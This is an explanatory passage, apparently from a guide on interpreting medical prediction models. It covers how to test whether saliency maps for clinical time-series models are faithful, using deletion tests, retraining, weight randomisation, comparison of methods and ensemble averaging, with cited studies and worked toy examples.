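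## Testing on patient data whether a map reflects the model

After choosing or correcting a saliency method, a developer still has to check its maps on real patient data. The usual check is a deletion test, in which the developer removes the highest-scored measurements and records how much the prediction changes. Small choices in how to run the test can reverse the ranking of methods.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

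Most deletion tests use two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the tester removes the highest-scored share $q$ of the cells. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those cells and removes the rest:

$$\text{comp}_q = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without top } q}), \qquad \text{suff}_q = f(x) - f(x_{\text{only top } q})$$

The output $f$ is usually the model's predicted probability of the outcome. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because keeping only the few cells it ranks highest should preserve the prediction.

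Suppose a patient's record has ten measurements. A model starts from a risk of 0.10 and adds 0.20 for lactate, 0.10 for blood pressure and 0.05 for heart rate, which gives 0.45. The other seven add nothing. Map A ranks the three important measurements first, in the right order. Map B ranks potassium first, then lactate and blood pressure.

| Share of cells | Comprehensiveness, A | Comprehensiveness, B | Sufficiency, A | Sufficiency, B |
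|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The average comprehensiveness over several shares is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Yeo and colleagues use shares from 5% to 50%.

### What to put in place of a removed value

In their November 2026 evaluation, Yeo and colleagues tested saliency methods on five models, each trained for three prediction tasks on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They removed measurements by deleting them from the record or by replacing them with either the variable's median in the training data or the patient's nearest reading of the same variable.

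Deleting a lactate result also removes the information that a doctor ordered the test. Replacing the result with a median keeps that information but can produce an impossible record, and using the patient's nearest reading in time is usually more realistic. In the earlier toy model, where risk depends on lactate and heart rate at hour 6, replacing the lactate of 4.0 mmol/l with the hour-5 value of 1.8 lowers the risk from 40% to 18%. But if a patient's lactate has been 4.0 for twelve hours, the nearest reading is also 4.0 and the prediction doesn't change, so a map that correctly marks that lactate gets no credit.

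The choice changes the ranking of methods. These are the AOPC scores for one of the five models, a transformer that sorts each value into a bin before reading it:

| Method | Deletion | Median | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Attention weights | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Temporal Saliency Rescaling | 0.112 | 0.098 | 0.063 |
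| Random scores | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

Attention weights come close to first place when the test deletes measurements, but they fall behind Integrated Gradients when it replaces their values in either way. The weights may partly reflect whether a measurement exists, which only deletion changes.

Integrated Gradients does best when the test replaces values with medians. It has an advantage in that test because Yeo and colleagues also used medians as its reference, so its scores estimate the effect of the same replacement. They had also tried a reference with no information but kept the median because it scored better.

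Their own method, the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder, had the highest AOPC on four of the five models when values were replaced with the nearest readings, on two when values were deleted, and on only one, by 0.001, when values were replaced with medians. They chose nearest readings as the main test because these come closest to a realistic change. That is a good reason, but the case for calling the method the most faithful is weaker because it leads on most models under only one of the three tests.

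None of the three replacements guarantees a realistic record, so the prediction may drop only because the altered record is unlike the training data. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, addressed this by training the model on altered records. They replaced up to 80% of each series with random noise, in blocks of up to seven time steps, and later used the same noise in the deletion test.

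On electrocardiograms, Integrated Gradients then scored well above random for all three models: 0.326 against 0.088 for a recurrent network, 0.313 against 0.047 for a convolutional network and 0.581 against 0.156 for a transformer. Kernel SHAP scored slightly below random for the convolutional network and the transformer. This is good evidence because the models had been trained with this noise. But a hospital would have to retrain an existing model to use this test.

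### When opposite effects cancel

Suppose a high lactate raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.20 and a normal urine output lowers it by 0.20. A good map ranks both at the top. Removing them together leaves the prediction unchanged, so comprehensiveness is zero. A worse map that picks two minor measurements, each raising the risk by 0.05, scores 0.10.

Jang and colleagues found this problem on MIMIC-III mortality predictions from a small recurrent network. They removed the top 10% of cells from an Integrated Gradients map and counted how many predictions switched between death and survival. When they sorted the cells by the absolute size of their scores, 2.6% of predictions switched. When they kept the signs, so that the removed cells all pushed the prediction in the same direction, 14.5% switched. The figure for ExtremalMask was 7.0%, so Integrated Gradients could look worse or better than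 ExtremalMask depending only on how its scores were sorted.

Their solution is to remove cells one at a time and add up the changes without letting them cancel:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the record without the $k$ cells that have the highest absolute scores, and $F$ gives the probabilities of all outcomes. CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference. In the example, lactate and urine output now contribute 0.20 each, and the worse map's two measurements contribute 0.05 each. Each change in probability enters the sum twice, once for death and once for survival, so the totals are 0.80 and 0.20.

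The table compares the cumulative measure after removing 50 cells and ordinary comprehensiveness after removing 20% of cells. Both tests replaced the removed values with zeros. TimeX++ trains a second network to select important cells.

| Method | Cumulative measure | Ordinary comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.001 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.204 | 0.234 |
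| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | −0.009 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.000 |

ExtremalMask is far ahead on ordinary comprehensiveness but well behind Integrated Gradients on the cumulative measure. Jang and colleagues also removed the lowest-scored cells first, and with ExtremalMask this changed the predictions considerably. They conclude that such masks tend to give a score of zero to measurements that count against the prediction, such as reassuring results for a patient with a high predicted risk.

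The cumulative measure also has a weakness, because it counts every small change in risk, even when the changes cancel out. If removing 50 irrelevant cells moved the risk up and down by 0.003 each time, the total would be 0.30, close to the score for Integrated Gradients, although the prediction ended where it began. This probably doesn't explain the Integrated Gradients score. Removing the 50 cells that FIT ranked highest gave a total of only 0.015, so the prediction does not change much with just any removal.

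Replacing removed values with zeros is a bigger concern. Integrated Gradients and TIMING both use zero as their reference, so they give no importance to a cell that already contains zero, and none of their 50 removals goes to a cell that the test can't change. When average values are used instead, the score falls to 0.172 for Integrated Gradients and 0.177 for TIMING, each with a standard error of 0.011. TIMING's advantage over the much older Integrated Gradients therefore depends largely on using zeros as the replacement.

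If a map has signs, a tester can avoid cancellation more directly by running two ordinary deletion tests. Removing the cells marked as raising the risk should lower the prediction, and removing those marked as lowering the risk should raise it. These tests also check the signs, which the cumulative measure does not check.

### How the methods compare on hospital records

Fan and colleagues published a broader comparison in March 2026, using PyHealth, an open-source library for medical prediction models. They trained three models to predict each of three outcomes in MIMIC-IV: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The models were a transformer, the recurrent network StageNet, and StageNet with an added attention layer. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples for each of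 the nine combinations of model and task, and scored every method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

| Method | Beat random scores | Lost to random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| GIM (a gradient method for language models) | 7 of 9 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 3 |

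If the comparisons were independent, a method no better than random would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time, so six wins are weak evidence that DeepLIFT or LIME finds anything useful in these models. DeepLIFT's three losses were all on models with attention.

Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, works only on the two models that have attention. On those models, it beat Integrated Gradients in four of six cases and was about 15 times faster. The lead is narrow, but the speed matters to a hospital that wants maps for every patient. But when Yeo and colleagues tested plain attention weights using nearest readings, the weights scored below Integrated Gradients on three of the four models that had them.

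Fan and colleagues attribute the method's poor result for the transformer on length of stay to the model's low accuracy (24%, compared with 59% for StageNet). That explanation is incomplete, because a faithful map should describe an inaccurate model too. Their paper also doesn't specify what replaces a removed value, and the other studies show how much this can matter. The combined score mostly measures comprehensiveness. Halving comprehensiveness halves the score, while raising sufficiency from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by only 11%.

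Yeo and colleagues tested more of the methods designed for time series. These are the AOPC scores with nearest readings, averaged over all tasks and both databases:

| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Temporal Saliency Rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
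| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 or 0.090 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Rescaling beat Integrated Gradients on every model, but only by 0.003 to 0.013. The bootstrap standard deviations were about 0.003. With medians, rescaling led on only one model, and with deletion it led on three. These gains are modest for a procedure that can require hundreds of extra maps per prediction.

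The autoencoder may lead partly because its selector is trained to optimise nearly the same quantity that the deletion test measures. The selector also learns to favour patterns that support the predicted outcome, so their effects rarely cancel. Yeo and colleagues ranked measurements by the absolute value of their Integrated Gradients scores, which mixes supporting and opposing measurements and may have lowered that method's result. But the training objective can't explain the whole lead, because on MIMIC-III mortality a selector with the same objective but no dictionary of patterns scored 0.038, compared with 0.149 for the full method.

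A method's score also depends on which patients it is tested on. Yeo and colleagues applied the MIMIC-III mortality model, without retraining, to later patients from the same hospital. The model was just as accurate, but the AOPC of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045, while the AOPC of attention weights barely changed (0.100 and 0.097). A hospital therefore can't assume that a method's published score will hold in its own unit.

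### Learned masks, by eye and by score

The deletion scores don't support learned masks as a default choice, though Yadav and Subbian recommended them for intensive care after looking at the maps of two HiRID patients. Dynamask scored below Integrated Gradients on four of the five models in the November 2026 comparison, and far below it on the cumulative measure. ExtremalMask did well on some measures and badly on others.

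STraTS may be an exception. The summary table lists Dynamask's score on this model as 0.034, but the six results for individual tasks and databases average 0.090, which would be the best score of any method. (For BAT, these results average 0.019 instead of 0.028.) Dynamask was also far ahead on STraTS with deletion, scoring 0.252 compared with 0.100 for rescaling. So masks can work very well on a particular model, and none of these studies tested the HiRID model that Yadav and Subbian used.

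The deletion test may also be a little unfair to Dynamask. If one of its near-binary masks marks 30% of a record, the order of the cells within that 30% means little, but the test still removes them in that order, starting with the top 5%.

### Clinical plausibility and the clinicians' panel

Yeo and colleagues tested the plausibility of maps by comparing them with SOFA organ-failure scores. Dynamask's AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.510 on the five models, so its maps were no more likely than random ones to highlight signs of organ failure. Integrated Gradients scored 0.545 to 0.596 and rescaling 0.566 to 0.625, which is better but still low.

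WinIT had the most plausible maps on two models, with AUROCs of 0.611 and 0.621, although its AOPC on those models was only about half that of Integrated Gradients. A map can therefore agree fairly well with medical knowledge while being a poor guide to the model. The SOFA standard is also narrow. It includes creatinine, platelets and blood pressure but not lactate, so a map that highlighted the constructed patient's lactate of 4.0 mmol/l would apparently score lower.

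Yeo and colleagues then asked four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to compare written explanations for 50 patients. A language model had written two for each patient. One was based on the autoencoder's five most important patterns, with their labels, and the other on the 75 cells that Integrated Gradients scored highest. These are the majority votes:

| Question | Autoencoder preferred | Integrated Gradients preferred | Tie |
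|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Which is more faithful to its source? | 4 | 4 | 42 |

In the faithfulness vote, the clinicians judged whether each text accurately reported the map or patterns behind it, not whether those reflected the model, so a perfect summary of a wrong map would have passed. They also used ties very differently, with one clinician calling 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another calling none.

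The labels probably explain much of the preference on concepts. A second language model judged the same explanations and preferred the autoencoder's by 33 to 15. When Yeo and colleagues removed labels such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" and their descriptions, its preference narrowed to 24 to 23. When they instead had a language model group the Integrated Gradients cells into concepts for each patient, the judging model preferred those explanations by 39 to 11. These results suggest that good wording affected the preferences more than the choice of saliency method did, although the clinicians did not repeat the comparison without labels. The model that wrote the explanations also had the patient's full table of values in every case, so it could produce a sensible explanation even from a poor map.

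### Right hours, wrong variables

A deletion test can miss over-weighting within a time step. Suppose a record has ten measurements in each of 48 hours, and the model uses only lactate and two blood pressures from the last hour. An accurate map ranks these three first, while a striped map gives all ten measurements in the last hour the same high score. The smallest share that Yeo and colleagues remove is 5%, or 24 of the 480 measurements, so the test removes all three measurements the model uses, whichever map it follows. Both maps therefore get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every share. Removing 50 measurements at a time has the same weakness in any record with fewer than 50 variables.

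The SOFA standard has a similar limitation. When several variables contribute to one organ's score, Yeo and colleagues assign them all the same severity for that hour, so a map that highlights every blood-pressure drug together with blood pressure can score well even if the model uses only one of them.

The following control is an original proposal and does not come from any of these studies. It keeps each hour's scores but assigns them to the wrong variables:

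1. Run a deletion test that removes only a few cells, starting with one.
2. Within each time step, shuffle the scores at random among the variables that someone measured at that step.
3. Repeat the test with the shuffled map, and average the results over about 100 shuffles.
4. Compare the two scores. If shuffling lowers the score clearly, the map contains information about which variables mattered. If the score stays about the same, the map may have found only the right hours.

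Suppose the last hour has five measurements, of which lactate adds 0.20 to the risk and blood pressure 0.10, and nothing else in the record matters. The table shows the average fall in risk:

| Cells removed | Accurate map | Accurate map, shuffled | Striped map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Shuffling the scores in the striped map would change nothing, because all five are equal. The test can't distinguish the maps when five cells are removed, so it has to start by removing fewer.

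This comparison is fairer than one with random cells from anywhere in the record. The developer removes the same number of measurements from the same hours for the real and shuffled maps, so any effect of making the record look strange should be similar for both. The comparison also takes little computation, since it needs new predictions but no new maps. For 200 patients, 100 shuffles and five sizes of removal, the developer runs the model about 100,000 times, which is fewer runs than WinIT needs for a single map of a 48-by-135 record.

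A small drop after shuffling doesn't prove the map is wrong. In circulatory failure, for example, the model may use most of an hour's measurements, so shuffling their scores would make little difference. Interactions can also hide the difference. In the toy model where lactate matters only together with heart rate, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so a shuffled map that picks the wrong one still gets the full score. A large drop shows only that the map chooses variables better than chance. A map that always favoured blood pressure could pass if the model usually relied on it, even if the map was wrong for a patient whose lactate drove the prediction. To test the timing, a developer can shuffle each variable's scores among the hours when it was measured.

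### Comparing deletion scores with a known answer

Researchers can use artificial data to check the deletion test itself. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted a pattern in series with one variable and 150 time steps. The pattern was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. For each series, they compared a deletion score with how well the map had located the pattern. The two measures agreed poorly, with average correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

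They also differed on which class had the better maps. The maps were better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight data sets when judged by the planted pattern, but better for the other class in six of eight when judged by the deletion score. The deletion score isn't necessarily wrong, because the models may not have used the whole pattern. A network can recognise a sudden rise from its edge alone. Even so, as in the 2020 benchmark, a high deletion score does not confirm that a map has found the signal that separates the classes.

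For a mortality model, this is a reason to report deletion scores separately for patients who died and those who survived. In the MIMIC-III data that Yeo and colleagues used, 14% of patients died, so an average over all patients mostly describes the maps of survivors, but a clinician is more likely to look at the map of a high-risk patient.

Researchers can test a map against a known answer by planting a signal in real patients' records. For example, they could divide intensive-care stays into two groups at random, raise one measured potassium value by 1 mmol/l in every record of one group, and train a model to tell the groups apart. Because the groups are random, only the altered potassium separates them, so an accurate model has to use it. The other variables keep their natural relationships, and researchers can check whether the map also highlights lactate or blood pressure at the same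 hour.

Such a test examines the saliency method on a new model rather than the hospital's own. Even in this test, some importance outside the potassium row could be correct. Potassium tends to rise when the kidneys fail, so a model could use creatinine to judge whether a potassium of 5.5 mmol/l is unexpected for that patient. Replacing the creatinine with another patient's value and rerunning the model would show whether the model uses it this way.

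## Checking whether retraining or another method gives the same map

A deletion test examines one map of one trained model. Developers can also change the model or the saliency method and see whether the map changes with it. There are three common ways to do this:

| Check | What the developer changes | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The random starting weights | Whether the map depends on accidents of training |
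| Weight randomisation | The learned weights, which random numbers replace | Whether the map depends on what the model learned |
| Comparing methods | The saliency method | Whether the map depends on one definition of importance |

None of these checks can prove that a map is faithful, and a bad method can pass any of them.

### Retraining the model

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) carried out all three checks on electrocardiograms in *Signal or noise?*. They had 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. The models received only each ten-second recording's median beat, a representative heartbeat that software computes by aligning all the beats. For each of nine diagnostic classes, such as atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, they trained ten convolutional networks from different random starting weights. The average AUROC was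 above 0.95 for every class. They applied 12 saliency methods to these 90 networks, producing more than 1.5 million maps.

Maps from two retrained networks had an average correlation of only 0.52 when made with the same method on the same recording. One map therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other (0.52 squared). Most methods averaged between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82, and Guided GradCAM, which combines a class activation map with gradients, was the least at 0.29. The averages for individual classes ranged from 0.54 to 0.62, all above 0.52, so the overall figure must come from a slightly different calculation.

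The median beat may have contributed to the disagreement. It discards most rhythm information, including the irregular timing that defines atrial fibrillation, so the networks had to rely on other signs and may have learned different ones.

Hospital records give similar results. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, retrained an LSTM that predicts death in MIMIC-IV, changing only the random seed or the order of the training data. A classifier could easily tell from the Shapley scores which model had produced them, which gave a consistency score of 0.024, close to the minimum of zero. This is a strict test, because a classifier can pick up small systematic differences that a clinician would not notice.

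Some of the variation can come from the saliency method, since methods such as Kernel SHAP and LIME use random samples. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that, for LSTMs trained on data from online courses, changing the model's random seed moved the importance scores much more than changing the saliency method's seed. A developer can check how much the method contributes by running it twice on the same model, with different seeds, before retraining.

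Retraining can also fail. When Pardo and colleagues trained their mortality model from scratch five times on MIMIC-IV, four runs reached an AUROC of about 0.93 and one reached only 0.61. A map from the failed run would not be evidence against the maps from the other four.

Retraining a model does not always change its map much. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of image models, LIME maps from ten versions of a network trained with different random seeds correlated at about 0.85. But LIME's simple approximations matched the networks only moderately well, so a stable map can still describe the model only roughly.

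### Different maps can both be faithful

Arends and colleagues treat differences between the maps of retrained networks as a fault in the saliency methods. They cite a principle called implementation invariance, which *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) defines as requiring the same explanation for any two models that give the same output for every input. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than equal outputs. Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) trained sets of models on two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The models had nearly identical overall performance, but for some patients their predicted probabilities varied widely enough to change the decision.

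Two models can make identical predictions for every real patient and still have different maps. This was true of the two blood-pressure models described earlier, and both maps were faithful. Watson and colleagues also found that the Shapley scores did well on measures of faithfulness for each retrained model, which suggests that the scores reflected real differences between the models.

This is a good defence if the reader wants to know what one hospital's model used for one patient, but not if the reader wants to learn about the disease. Suppose a map highlights lactate at hour 6, while the maps of nine equally accurate models highlight blood pressure. A paper that presented lactate as a new warning sign would be reporting a result of the random seed. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes this problem in genetics, where equally accurate models can point to different sets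 of genes. If all ten maps agreed on lactate, this objection would no longer apply, but lactate might still be only a sign of some other problem.

A hospital that retrains its model every year could show clinicians a different map for a patient whose data and predicted risk have not changed.

To compare maps fairly, a developer should first check that the retrained models give a patient similar predictions. Comparing group scores, such as one score for all blood pressures, also helps. If the group scores agree while the individual cells differ, the models are probably using the same information from different columns.

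### A thousand models with attention

In the largest retraining study of clinical time series, *When Attention Fails* (2025), Yadav and Subbian trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM with attention, each from a different random start, to predict mortality and classify patients by severity. The attention weights for the same patient differed significantly between versions. Yadav and Subbian inspected the weights, found no consistent focus on the same variables at the same times, and concluded that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) had already reported unstable attention in smaller experiments, particularly on diabetes data from MIMIC.

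This seems to conflict with the results of Fan and colleagues, who found gradient-weighted attention to be among the most faithful methods. But raw attention weights leave out what the model does with the inputs afterwards. Suppose two models each add 0.20 to a patient's risk because of lactate and ignore potassium:

| | Attention weight | Effect per unit of weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
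| Model C, lactate | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Model C, potassium | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D, lactate | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Model D, potassium | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Raw attention ranks lactate first in model C and potassium first in model D, although the two models make the same predictions. Multiplying each attention weight by its effect per unit, which is the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, gives the same correct scores for both models. Real models show signs of this problem. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019), attention weights correlated only modestly with gradients in an LSTM, and most predictions stayed the same under alternative attention weights.

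The studies also differ in that Yadav and Subbian compared maps between models, while Fan and colleagues tested how well a map described the model it came from. Even a perfectly faithful method will give different maps for models that use different evidence, and a method that always highlighted the last hour would give the same map whether or not the models used that hour. The inconsistency across the 1,000 models is therefore strong evidence against treating raw attention as a finding about a patient's illness, but weaker evidence that raw attention misdescribes any particular model. Repeating the comparison with gradient-weighted attention would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the models.

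A study of genetic predictors of height also suggests that importance scores can become more correct without becoming more stable. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, planted artificial variants with known effects and separately measured stability across ten retrained networks. Adding SmoothGrad's noise averaging increased the share of planted variants in the top 1% of scores by about 0.16, but stability barely changed.

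### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced weight randomisation, which replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the saliency map changes. If a method still gives much the same map, the map can't be showing what the model learned. For a model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. A tester can randomise the whole network at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer only. Adebayo and colleagues also proposed comparing the map with one from a model trained on shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods they tested fully passed both checks.

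Arends and colleagues randomised one of their atrial fibrillation networks layer by layer, starting at the output. Within three steps, the correlation with the original map fell for every method, about as fast as the network's AUROC did. The correlation ended near zero for most methods. It fell more slowly and never quite reached zero for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals).

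SmoothGrad had also been the most consistent method under retraining. Some of that consistency may therefore come from the network's structure and the shape of the heartbeat, which are the same in every version. But SmoothGrad did best when Arends and colleagues tested whether the maps found data points that mattered. They replaced the highest-scored 30% of each recording, 1% at a time, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little noise:

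| Method that chose the points | AUROC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Gradient; gradient × input; DeepLIFT with Shapley values | about 0.65 |
| Most others | about 0.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.92 |

So SmoothGrad's maps probably contain both information about the model and a pattern unrelated to training. The main text gives no result for randomly chosen points, so it's hard to tell how much of each drop comes from the added noise. GradCAM probably did poorly because, like the class activation maps discussed earlier, it has only one score per time step and can't distinguish between the eight electrocardiogram leads that the network received.

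Comparing signed scores can make this test too easy to pass. Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's average slope by its distance from the reference, so a lactate four standard deviations above the mean tends to get a large score even from a random network. The sign of that score is random, so the correlation with the original map averages near zero over many random networks. But a clinician who looked only at colour intensity would still see lactate highlighted nearly every time. A developer should therefore compare absolute scores as well.

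The test has other limits. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that maps of pure noise pass easily because they change every time. A map may also score well for changing when the model's output has hardly changed. Failing the test isn't always conclusive either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result depended on the data and the task, and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

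### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six saliency methods on four data sets, using models that included LSTMs, and found that the methods often disagreed about the same model. The data scientists interviewed and surveyed for the paper had no principled way to decide which method to trust. Given how often methods disagree, Pardo and colleagues understandably took the agreement of three methods as reassurance about their mortality maps.

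But methods can agree because they share a flaw. In the earlier heart-rate example, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values agree perfectly, yet all three change sign depending on the reference. Methods can also use the same filled-in measurements, or the same replacement values that create combinations no patient could have. With any gradient method, the shared input layer can brighten a whole column of the map.

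Some methods also perform nearly the same calculation, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. In the electrocardiogram study, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad correlated at 0.96 with GradientSHAP, which also averages gradients between reference values and the patient's record. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. Arends and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the methods measuring different quantities, so disagreement between two maps doesn't show that either is wrong.

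A flaw can also make maps from a single method agree with one another. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same stretch of real data at different positions in a longer record of noise and compared how the maps ranked its cells. With Integrated Gradients, the average rank correlation across five data sets ranged from 0.92 to 0.995 for LSTMs and from 0.03 to 0.45 for transformers. However, an LSTM's gradients can fade with distance from the end of the record, and a map that mostly ranked cells by how recent they were would also score well on this test.

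Developers can train a model so that different explanation methods give similar maps, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does by making agreement part of the training objective. That agreement is partly a product of the training, so it is weaker evidence that the maps are right.

Comparing methods is most useful when their weaknesses differ. A developer could compute Integrated Gradients with an average patient as the reference, then replace the whole lactate row with rows from several real patients and rerun the model. If lactate ranks first both times, its ranking doesn't depend on gradients or on one choice of reference. It could still depend on carried-forward values, which both calculations use.

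### Averaging several models and showing the spread

Instead of choosing one retrained model, a developer can keep them all. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, trained ten networks, rescaled each class activation map to run from 0 to 1, and calculated the mean and standard deviation at every time step:

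$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_{m,t}, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_{m,t}-\mu_t)^2}$$

Here $r_{m,t}$ is the score from model $m$ at time $t$, and $M$ is the number of models. On a small set of single heartbeats, two individual networks shared on average 57% of their five highest-scored time steps, while two ensembles shared 82%. Averaging also improved accuracy slightly. On artificial data with nine relevant time steps, an ensemble's ten highest-scored steps included 80.0% of the relevant ones, compared with 76.5% for a single network.

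A large gain in consistency is what simple arithmetic predicts. If each map is a common pattern plus an independent deviation, and single maps correlate at $r$, then averages of $M$ maps correlate at

$$\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}$$

With ten models, the electrocardiogram study's 0.52 would rise to 0.92, and even Guided GradCAM's 0.29 would rise to 0.80. The formula gives the same results if the shared pattern is an error, such as a vertical stripe.

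Wickstrøm and colleagues also hide uncertain scores by setting a score to zero when its standard deviation is above the average for that patient. For one patient with an infection after surgery, this left only the rise in C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, around days 12 and 13. The rule is easy to apply, but its cutoff varies by patient, which causes errors that a fixed limit would avoid. If three time steps have standard deviations of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, the rule hides the last score, although it barely differs between models. If they are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50, it keeps the first two scores, although they differ widely between models.

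Whether the average map is faithful depends on which prediction the hospital uses. With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values and a fixed reference, the average of ten models' maps is exactly the map of their average prediction, as long as nobody rescales the maps before averaging them. If the hospital uses only one of the models, the average map also reflects nine models that had no part in the patient's prediction.

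An average can also hide distinct explanations. These are the two blood-pressure models again:

| | Systolic | Diastolic | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The average row matches neither model. Showing the range next to it would reveal the disagreement over individual pressures.

Watson and colleagues tried to remove such differences by training the models in an ensemble to produce similar Shapley scores. This raised consistency from 0.024 to 0.101 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.586 to 0.937 on a diabetes task, but accuracy on the diabetes task fell from 83% to 72%. Averaging the weights from ten late checkpoints of a single training run takes less compute. It reached a consistency of 0.153 on MIMIC-IV but made consistency worse on two genetic tasks.

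*Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, a method for critical-care data, uses dropout to estimate uncertainty for each variable at each time. This avoids training many models, but dropout randomly varies a single trained model, so it may miss the different solutions that retraining would find.

A developer could display the average map along with the lowest and highest score for each important cell. For example, a clinician might see that lactate at hour 6 adds 15 percentage points to the predicted risk on average, but between 2 and 30 points depending on the model. If the scores split the models into two groups, such as five that rely on lactate and five that rely on blood pressure, two maps would be clearer than one average.

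## What happens when clinicians rely on a faulty map

Suppose the example patient's potassium at hour 6 is slightly high, at 5.4 mmol/l instead of 4.2. The toy model ignores potassium, so the predicted risk is still 40%. But the hospital's software computes its map by hiding the whole hour-6 column at once, so potassium gets the same score as lactate and heart rate. A doctor who answers the alert sees the lactate of 4.0, the heart rate of 120 and the potassium of 5.4 all marked in the same shade of red.

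High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and doctors know how to treat it. The doctor orders an electrocardiogram and a second potassium test, stops an infusion that contains potassium and checks the kidneys, all of which is reasonable for a potassium of 5.4. But the search for the cause of the high lactate, which could be an infection or internal bleeding, starts an hour later than it could have. If the potassium had been a normal 4.2, the doctor would probably have dismissed the red cell on the map. Doctors are most easily persuaded by a misplaced score when the value in the cell is slightly abnormal, as many values in intensive care are.

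This map could lead the doctor into four errors, including pursuing the wrong variable and misjudging when the deterioration began. The heart rate first jumped at hour 2, but only hour 6 is red, so the doctor might look for a cause around hour 5 and overlook a drug that the patient received at hour 1. The map correctly shows that the model uses only hour 6, but that doesn't mean the patient began to deteriorate then.

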